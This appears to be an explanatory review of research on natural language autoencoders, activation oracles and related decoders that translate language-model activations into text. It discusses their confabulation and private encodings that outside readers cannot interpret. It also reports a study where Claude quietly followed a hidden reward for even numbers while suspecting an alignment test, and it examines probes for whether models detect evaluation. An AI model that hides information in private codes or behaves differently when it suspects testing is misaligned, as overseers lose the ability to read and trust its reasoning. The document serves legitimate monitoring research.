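If training for reconstruction favored true statements, it should correct an NLA that starts out writing false ones. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They trained one NLA in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

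By the end of training, the NLA that had learned from false summaries could rebuild activations from its renderings almost as well as the ordinary one, with an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims to be accurate about the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA.

Training did remove other kinds of bad text. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbaliser learned to end every rendering with it, then stopped completely within the first 12% of the main training stage. The sentence took up space and couldn't help tell activations apart, because it was the same for all of them. Training doesn't put the same pressure on a false claim that varies with the activation, since such a claim can help distinguish one activation from another.

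Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for how the false renderings could produce such good reconstructions. One is that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that a rendering's final paragraph, which describes the last token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraphs of ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims followed a pattern. If texts about Latin American crafts regularly led to claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portuguese villages" as a sign of Latin American crafts.

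### Private codes

Wording that works like this is a private code, because the pair gives it a meaning that no outside reader would, as the two translators did with the Finnish word for "left".

Dingeto looked for private codes in a setting where he knew every fact. He trained small models on stories made from templates, each with a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation could not contain the last two. For one story, the rendering had a reconstruction score of 0.94, and flipping each detail gave these results:

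| Detail | In the story | In the rendering | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three of the false details mattered, while the only correct one hardly did. "Paint" mattered most, although nothing about the activity had happened yet, so the pair must have been using that word to encode something else.

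Codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. To check that they were private, Dingeto used an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's renderings. Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions affected the score with the original reconstructor, compared with between 8% and 23% with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, which they would not have done if the independent reconstructor had simply been worse.

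Tests of larger NLAs have found little sign of codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased renderings from their Claude NLAs, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. In the checkpoint that Denamganaï tested, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction 2.1% of the way to another conversation's rendering, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2%. Any convention the pair had developed therefore depended more on word order than on word choice. But 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way, and a human reader could not have predicted which ones.

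These findings are compatible with Dingeto's, partly because the settings are very different. His verbalisers had to fill five slots from lists of 6 to 20 words. If a rendering has to name an object and the activation holds other useful information, the choice of object is one of the few ways to encode that information. A verbaliser that writes several paragraphs of free text has room to state it openly, and a penalty discourages it from departing far from the summaries' style.

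The tests also detect different kinds of code. Paraphrasing can expose a code in spelling, punctuation or the choice between synonyms, but it can miss a code made of consistently false statements, because a paraphrase keeps the false claims. If "mirror" is a code for something, "looking-glass" or the French "miroir" will probably work almost as well, because the reconstructor is a language model that has learned to associate these words. Dingeto's independent reconstructor can catch this kind of code, but he used it only on the template stories.

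One result from the Claude NLAs fits this worry. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite renderings to make them coherent, partly by removing contradictions, the FVE dropped substantially. They attribute the drop to lost information, which seems right. But some of that information may have come from false claims, since two contradictory claims can't both be true.

There is better evidence that the larger NLAs don't depend on private codes for most of their content. Lek and colleagues gave renderings from four released NLAs to an unrelated language model, which saw neither the activation nor the original text. The model answered classification questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, and it picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An outside reader could not do this if the information were mainly in code. A test by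 Audrey Anurin, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that some of the content is specific to a verbaliser and the reconstructor trained with it. A reconstructor trained for one model could use renderings from another model's verbaliser, but it lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the improvement from the main training stage. Private wording may account for part of that loss, and differences in how the two models represent text for the rest.

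### Evidence that true claims matter more

The reconstruction score is somewhat related to whether the claims in a rendering are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, and a smaller Claude model split the renderings into claims and judged each one against the text. The team then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern is noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any individual claim.

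Šekrst and Geld think this shows that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. If the score measured truth, they argue, a false claim would lower it just as much whether or not the claim was near the subject. That test is too strict, because a false claim near the subject usually implies something true. For example, one rendering of a text about Korean historical records included the claim that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not use that name, but a reader who believed the claim would still learn that the text was about Korean history.

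The deletion results don't conflict with the flipping results, because deletion compares claims about different things, while flipping compares two versions of the same claim. Deleting a true statement of the topic may worsen the reconstruction far more than deleting a false date. True claims can then matter more on average even if the reconstruction is equally good whether any particular date is right or wrong.

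The same study supports reading renderings for their themes. Zhang and Turner report accuracy rates for the Opus 4.6 NLA of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims that name a person or thing, and 24% for claims about details. Even claims about themes were wrong about a third of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across positions were more likely to be true. A likely reason is that the topic stays the same from one token to the next, while the verbaliser's made-up details change. If so, recurrence may often just indicate that a claim is about the theme, and it would add less to our confidence in a claim we already know is thematic.

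Nobody deleted or reversed a characterising claim, such as one about what the model was planning, while knowing whether the claim was true. The modest link between truth and reconstruction may therefore not hold for such claims.

### Does training reduce confabulation?

If deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, further training should make verbalisers more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this might happen, but the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. They take this as some evidence that the main training stage doesn't itself encourage confabulation.

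When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on smaller open models (versions of Qwen, Gemma and Apertus), the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support rose along with the FVE. Zhang and Turner found the same with their ordinary NLA, where the share of accurate claims fell from 21% after the summary stage to 7.6% at the end of training. The difference from the Claude results may be due to model size, training settings or how each team judged claims, but no one has separated their effects.

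Lek and colleagues examined four released NLAs and found that the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their claims. The share of false claims is lower, because a correct claim about what the model expects next may have no support in the text so far. Even so, a reader has little reason to believe a specific claim on its own.

More training also made the renderings more useful. Lek and colleagues compared each rendering with one for a very similar text that had a different answer to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to who lent the book. After the training on summaries, an outside model typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the correct rendering as with the other one. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to between three and eleven times. The renderings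 carried more information about their particular text even as a larger share of their claims went unsupported. Checking only whether renderings helped to answer questions and checking them line by line would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether they were improving.

Lek and colleagues tried to keep the renderings' added usefulness without the added confabulation by changing the reconstructor's task. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the rendering and has to remove the noise. A rendering that narrows the activation down to east or west now earns some reward, because it can rule out north when the noisy copy lies between north and east. In all three models, the renderings kept most of their added usefulness, and confabulation grew less than with the ordinary method. But the reward still depends only on predicting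 the activation, and the team acknowledges that it may still favour unsupported wording.

Denamganaï proposes training NLAs directly to prefer true descriptions over alternatives with one false claim, while Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to check. Denamganaï's method would need claims already known to be true or false. Claims about the text can be checked, but checking claims about plans and beliefs requires the knowledge that the decoder is supposed to provide.

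For current NLAs, Šekrst and Geld recommend listing identifying and characterising claims separately, so that readers can see which ones the score supports. They also recommend publishing the error rate for checkable claims next to the FVE and treating it as a lower bound on the error rate for claims nobody can check. Publishing the rate is a good idea, but it may not be a lower bound, because nobody has shown that verbalisers are at least as unreliable about a model's processing as about its input.

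## Reading the state or guessing from context

Even a true claim in a rendering may not be a translation, because the decoder may have got it from somewhere other than the model's state. Suppose a language model reads "My name is Maria Silva". Someone gives a decoder the model's activations and asks where the person comes from, and it answers "Brazil". The decoder may have read this from the activations, if the model represented her as Brazilian. But the decoder is also a language model, so it could have recovered only the name and inferred the country from where that name is common. In that case, it would have given the same answer if the model had represented her as Portuguese, or had not represented her nationality at all.

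In this shortcut, the decoder first recovers the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion. It then answers as any reader of the text might. If Maria Silva really is Brazilian, checking the answer against the facts won't reveal the shortcut.

### A baseline that sees only the text

One control is to ask a language model the same question, giving it the original text but no activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) compares this control with two decoding methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for a copy of the model that has had no additional training, and lets the copy continue writing. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a copy to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or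 an athlete's sport.

With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline each answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. Patchscopes scored 38%, even though the researchers counted it as right if its output for any layer contained the answer. With Ministral 8B, LIT scored 61%, the baseline 68% and Patchscopes 27%.

Li and colleagues also checked that a text can be reconstructed from its activations (text inversion). They trained a model to do this on 8.8 million passages, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, compared with LIT's 79%, and 76% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with LIT's 84%. A decoder could therefore get most of LIT's score by reconstructing the text and answering from it, though the experiment doesn't show that LIT does this.

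A tie with the baseline is weaker evidence against a decoder than it looks, because the baseline was a copy of the model under study. When it read the text, it computed the same activations, so it had the state as well as the text. The tie does show that these questions can't establish whether a decoder reads anything beyond the text, and that an auditor who had the text could have asked the model instead. A sharper test needs facts that the model under study has learned and the decoder hasn't.

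### People who don't exist

For this purpose Li and colleagues invented people. Each had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The researchers fine-tuned the model under study on biographies and interviews of these people, and kept them from the decoders. In the first version of the dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes fit what the names suggest. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third uses made-up names and made-up attributes. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

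| Dataset | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored well on the first dataset, but its score fell to almost nothing after the facts were shuffled. When the decoder received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The decoder was giving the answers that the names suggested rather than reporting what the model had learned.

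The zeros in the last row, like the zeros both methods scored on the other five attributes, are harder to interpret. A model can know someone's favourite board game without retrieving it every time it reads the person's name, and then the activations would hold nothing for a decoder to find. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the dataset and found that their fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The researchers suspect that the activations don't encode such knowledge robustly.

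Li and colleagues' reverse experiment avoids this difficulty. They taught the made-up facts to the decoder but not to the model under study, so a faithful translation should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, with an average of 27%. Some of each score is probably guesswork, since every attribute had at most ten possible values, but LIT did no better when both models had learned the facts, averaging 24%.

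### How an oracle learns to answer

Activation oracles extend LIT with more training data of more kinds. An activation enters the oracle after its second layer, at a placeholder token. If *h* is the oracle's own activation there and *v* is the activation from the model under study, the oracle continues with

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, so activations from different layers all arrive at a comparable strength.

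Well over half of the oracles' training examples involve predicting nearby tokens. Any text can supply such examples without human labels, and adding them improved the oracles on most of Karvonen and colleagues' tests. But predicting the preceding tokens is text inversion, so an oracle gets a lot of practice at the shortcut.

One test of the oracles used 100 invented people with shuffled attributes. The model under study was trained on their biographies, then given only "My name is" and a name. The oracle was built from the original model, which had never seen the biographies. With open models, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, so they were wrong about six times in seven, but untrained copies were right only about 5% of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The shuffled answers can't be inferred from the names or from general knowledge, so the gain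 over untrained copies is evidence that the oracles read something the model knew.

### What the question contributes

An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, one question was worded as both "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

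*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested two questions on the same activations, which covered the tokens where the model stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, unless the same wording has worked on activations that certainly contain it.

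Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet in 83% of random pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary case, it gave "Yes" relatively more weight in the sycophantic case. The activations had affected the oracle, but not enough to change its answer.

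An oracle can also use the question to make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, its answer was that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in people's minds. They find such fabrications harder to detect than a verbaliser's, because an oracle builds them around whatever the question mentions.

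The simplest check is to ask the oracle the question without giving it any activations. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with Chinese models that withhold facts about politically sensitive subjects. An oracle made from Qwen correctly reported that Qwen was hiding information about the Tiananmen protests and the persecution of Falun Gong. But on these two subjects, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with real ones. It had learned the facts in its original training, and oracle training had apparently weakened its tendency to withhold them.

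Repeated sampling can filter out some wrong answers. In a test where the oracle had to name a model's secret word, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per case and kept only cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19% of the cases and raised accuracy from 47% to 94%. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among twenty samples was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free-text answers, while the oracle's own numerical confidence ratings were useless. Agreement helps with secret words because general knowledge doesn't make one word more likely than another. It would not help with Maria Silva, because a decoder that guesses from the name would produce "Brazil" every time.

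### Claims nobody asked for

The verbaliser described the user as a Russian speaker without being asked about Russian, which is a good reason to give the claim more weight. A claim's weight depends on how much more often the decoder makes it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" in 90% of the cases where the model does and 45% of the cases where it doesn't. A "yes" then doubles the odds that the model thinks so. Now suppose a verbaliser mentions Russian unprompted in 30% of the first group and 1% of the second. It misses most of the true cases, but a mention multiplies the odds by 30.

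The 1% is the most worrying figure. The verbaliser wasn't naming languages at random, but the prompt might contain something, such as missing articles, that would make any attentive reader think of Russian. The verbaliser could pick up traces of this in the activation and infer Russian itself, even if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbaliser could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation. They expect it to do so less than a model that rereads the conversation and answers a follow-up question, because the verbaliser sees only one activation. They also say that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five tests they used to track NLAs during training, so those tests don't rule out guessing from context.

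An input-only control for the Russian case would take a model that had not learned from the malformed data, show it the English prompt up to the same token, and ask it for an open-ended description of the writer. If it also wrote "Russian", the rendering would be little evidence about Claude in particular. If it never did, the verbaliser must have used information that an ordinary reader of the prompt doesn't have.

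### What a transcript leaves open

Denamganaï's strict definition of what an activation contains also applies to anything else a monitor might read, such as a transcript, several activations or a chain of thought. Even the most capable reader can be certain of a claim from a transcript alone only if the claim is true of every possible run that would have produced that transcript.

In two runs with identical transcripts, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies "Canberra". In the second run, researchers add a vector to one activation. The vector makes the model suspect a test but is too weak to change the reply. The transcript shows that the user asked about Australia, but it doesn't show whether the model suspects a test, which is true only in the second run. Someone who reads only the transcript must give the same answer about the model's suspicion for both runs, and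 will be right about one of them. A monitor that reliably does better must be using the activation.

A monitor with both the transcript and an activation can settle every claim the transcript settles, so the activation can give it an advantage only on claims the transcript leaves open. A monitor with only the activation may do worse than a reader of the transcript on questions about the conversation, because an activation may not keep every detail. If the text and common knowledge were enough to answer Li and colleagues' questions about currencies and athletes, those questions could not have shown an advantage for decoders.

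In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word. An NLA trained for the original model named the word a copy was concealing at 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, depending on the model, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same each time.

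Oracles did much worse on a test of the same form. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary figure. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's responses to both versions, and gave the oracle activations from only those phrases. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, which shows that its verdicts depended almost entirely on the words. The activations may not have held the answer, however, since the model may not have noticed that anything was missing. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test, say it uses questions where the model doesn't recognise the gap.

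Denamganaï's definition covers runs of every possible model. For a single known model, however, anyone with the weights and the complete input can rerun the model and compute every activation, unless somebody has interfered with the run. Without such interference, the activations add no information beyond the input and weights, but they can still save the reader a lot of work.

This may explain a result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost all of 32 wordings of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA renderings of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently held conclusions that it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate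 than Qwen from the text alone. Whether a rendering passes an input-only control can therefore depend on which model reads the input, and the control is stricter with a stronger model.

Some claims cannot be settled from either the transcript or a single activation, such as whether the model would have answered differently without a misleading hint. Two models could produce the same activation on the original prompt and react differently to an edited one. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Their own NLAs also stopped improving at detecting a hint's influence after early training, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

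### Recovering the text first

One way to reduce invention is to separate reading the activation from answering questions about it. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, 2026) train a model to reconstruct a short text, of up to 64 tokens, from the activation at the text's last token. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer names the wrong host for an awards ceremony, a researcher can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction.

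After ordinary training on reconstruction, they sample eight reconstructions of each text and train the model to prefer those that preserve the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised the gist score from 0.45 with the best earlier method to 0.63, and the detail score from 0.53 to 0.62. The reconstructions also became repetitive. For the model version that did best on gist, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats grew from 1.5% to 37%.

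Recovering the input text differs from translating the model's state. Suppose a model processes "She sat by the bank" and represents "bank" as a riverbank. A translation of its state should mention a river, but a perfect reconstruction would contain only the original sentence, and training would penalise the mention of a river as an error. A perfect reconstruction would also be identical for the three copies that conceal different words. As this method gets better at its task, its output gets closer to the text that auditors already have.

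Reconstructing the text is still useful for finding out what a state has kept. If the reconstruction preserves the topic but loses the date, the activation may no longer contain the date, or the reconstructing model may have failed to find it. Reconstruction can also help when two agents exchange vectors in place of text, because there is no transcript. The sender's text may be most of what a reader wants, though it won't show how the receiver interpreted the message.

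Rewarding accuracy has a similar limit. Bazzani and Mossing ended NLA training with 50 steps in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. The renderings became substantially more accurate about the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the renderings became vague and heavily hedged. In both cases the judge could check only claims that the text confirms or contradicts, so it could not reward correct claims about how the model interpreted the text.

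Bauer and colleagues try to train oracles to rely less on the text. Another model splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This and other changes, such as reading several layers at once, raised the oracle's score on tests for invented content from 69% to 85% (higher is better). However, in an early run, a model trained on the same task with the preceding text instead of activations performed about as well. The team is too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. The training answers also come from what the model went on to write, so the oracle isn't trained on thoughts the model never writes down.

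## Changing the state to test what the rendering says

The controls so far compare a rendering with a text without changing anything in the model. Researchers can also change the state that the rendering describes, let the model continue, and see whether its behaviour changes as the rendering implies. Suppose a state is rendered as the model deciding to soften bad news. If that rendering is right, weakening the state should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly. If the state is really an estimate of the reader's social class, weakening it might change the model's vocabulary but shouldn't make the model blunter. Because the two descriptions predict different behaviour, changing the state can refute one of them.

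### From Austin to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". An attribution graph suggested it did both. One path ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote the word "Austin", and a more direct path skipped the Texas features.

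The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because its features belong to a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of Claude. The researchers tested the hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

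That answer is better evidence about the California features than about the Texas ones, because the California features might have produced "Sacramento" whatever the Texas features did. The interpretation of the Texas features therefore also depends on the suppression tests, which broadly had the effects the graph predicted. A further test could activate the California features in a sentence about a state's largest city. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if those features represent California, but not if they only promote the word "Sacramento".

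Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas experiment the best standard available, with the reservation that its features come from a substitute model. But the answer comes from the original model, so a substitute that misdescribed the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. Lindsey and colleagues also rely most on the model's final answers. Their method holds earlier activations at the altered values, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features agree with the graph. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

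### From rabbit to mouse

An NLA lets researchers intervene by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the man and the carrot, whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the rendering at the line break already mentions a rabbit. To test whether the model was planning its rhyme there, the researchers took these steps:

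1. They edited the rendering, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited renderings into two vectors.
3. They subtracted the first vector from the second to get the difference, Δ.
4. They added Δ to the model's real activation *h* at the line break, with a chosen strength α: *h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.
5. The model wrote the second line.

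With α at 0.5 or more, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the edit as successful only about half the time. Some completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. Lindsey and colleagues earlier tested this possibility in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing its "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green". The rhyme changed only when they intervened at the line break, which is hard to explain if the features just promote a word. The NLA experiment intervened only at the line break, so it lacks this control.

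A successful edit is evidence only for the words that changed. Both versions of the couplet's rendering included the invented line about a white jacket, so the subtraction removed most of whatever that line contributed.

The formula also gives Δ the same length no matter how little the edit moved the reconstruction. In the NLA that Denamganaï tested, changing one claim moved the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, less than a light paraphrase did. An angle of 1.6 degrees between vectors of length 1 is a difference of about 0.028, which a strength of 0.5 would multiply by about 18. Much of a difference that small could come from the edit's wording rather than its meaning. Researchers could check this by steering with the difference between two paraphrases, scaled to the same length. If that changed the rhyme as often as the edit did, the edit's meaning would not explain the effect.

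A failed edit is also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning. The claim about a plan may also be true of Opus 4.6, but at another layer.

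### From reward to penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the edit did not contain the expected answer. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The renderings referred to the reward for even numbers and to a suspicion that this was a test of the model's alignment.

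The researchers chose the last character of the formula's closing tag, where the renderings emphasized the reward, and changed "reward" to "penalty" in them. They averaged the differences from five renderings, added the result at that position only, and repeated this ten times with new renderings. Every answer was still a number, but odd answers became much more common than before, and more common than with a random vector of the same kind.

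Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rendering captured a belief that comes before the choice of a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer the weaker conclusion that the state is causally connected to the choice but could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward certain answers. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers.

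Researchers could test the last possibility by using the same vector in a prompt that rewards odd numbers while the user asks for an even one. If the vector turns a reward into a penalty, the model should switch to even numbers. If the vector just favours odd numbers, the model should keep giving them.

Even then, the edit would only show how the model responds to a new claim. It could respond that way even if its state had never contained the old one. Removing the supposed reward information, without adding anything about a penalty, would test the original rendering more directly. If that information made the model choose even numbers, removing it should make the model choose odd numbers again.

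But a true claim can fail that test as well. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied features that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. Removing a feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, yet with fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of prompts. The information evidently reached the answer by other routes. In prompts with new wording, the features still responded to the same names but had considerably weaker effects, so one successful intervention may not generalise.

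The reward result is fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the model's public interface.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested by changing conditions that should make this suspicion stronger or weaker, and seeing whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

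They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged two of 50 control coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and the team took this 4% as an approximate noise level. The flagged rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from the coding sessions.

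Next they steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt that mentioned testing and for a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

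All three manipulations moved the measure as predicted. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would do the same. Their objection is most convincing for the first and third manipulations, which changed the look of the prompts along with the reason to suspect a test. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the steering result, because the steering vector came from matched prompts. But the researchers had themselves added a representation of testing, so the result shows that the verbaliser can report such a representation, not what the unsteered state was. Bazzani and Mossing check the same ability in their own NLAs by adding vectors for 58 concepts and seeing whether the concepts appear in the renderings.

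### Realistic tests and artificial requests

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need prompts for which the readings lead to different predictions. The predictions below assume that the model believes the claims in each prompt.

| Prompt | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state tracks artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark question in its usual format | High | High |
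| An everyday request from a customer | Low | Low |
| The same request, after a notice that staff are posing as customers to check the assistant | High | Low |
| A benchmark question from a teacher who asks whether its wording is clear enough for tomorrow's class | Low | High |

Comparing benchmarks with ordinary use covers only the first two rows, where the readings agree.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a similar experiment on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Devbunova then had another model rewrite users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as benchmark questions. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing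 their structure had almost no effect, so the probe had evidently learned to recognise the format.

A second probe, trained on tests and real requests in both formats, made the same mistake with only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites this as recovering a genuine signal of context, which seems too generous. The tests in everyday wording were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, which may give the model no reason to suspect a test. The second probe classified all of them as tests, so it may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Devbunova acknowledges that these prompts are only an approximation.

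A better test would vary one sentence and keep the rest of the prompt identical. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this with 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair refers to a test or benchmark, and the other reads like a request for help. This controls for format, but a state that responds to any talk of tests would still pass. The two coding sessions that Anthropic's measure flagged show that this risk is real. In the customer example, the control prompt could say that staff are posing as customers to check the human agents. Both prompts would then mention a test, but only one would describe a test of the model.

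If the measure were high in the last three rows except the second, the state might respond to both belief and format, or the verbaliser might use the same phrase for two states. To help interpret this mixed result, researchers could transfer the state from the conversation with the disguised staff into the ordinary one and see whether the model becomes more careful about following rules. If it only started to list lettered answers, the format reading would look more plausible.

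### Many explanations for one network

Several explanations can pass the same interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another way is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

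The network was small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers found 85 parts of it that could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons of each part as steps in a calculation. This gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed every intervention, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. The researchers did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new explanation, so these rivals differ by more than the relabelling that Quine's proxy functions allow.

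Larger networks had far more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Language models are very large and perform many tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

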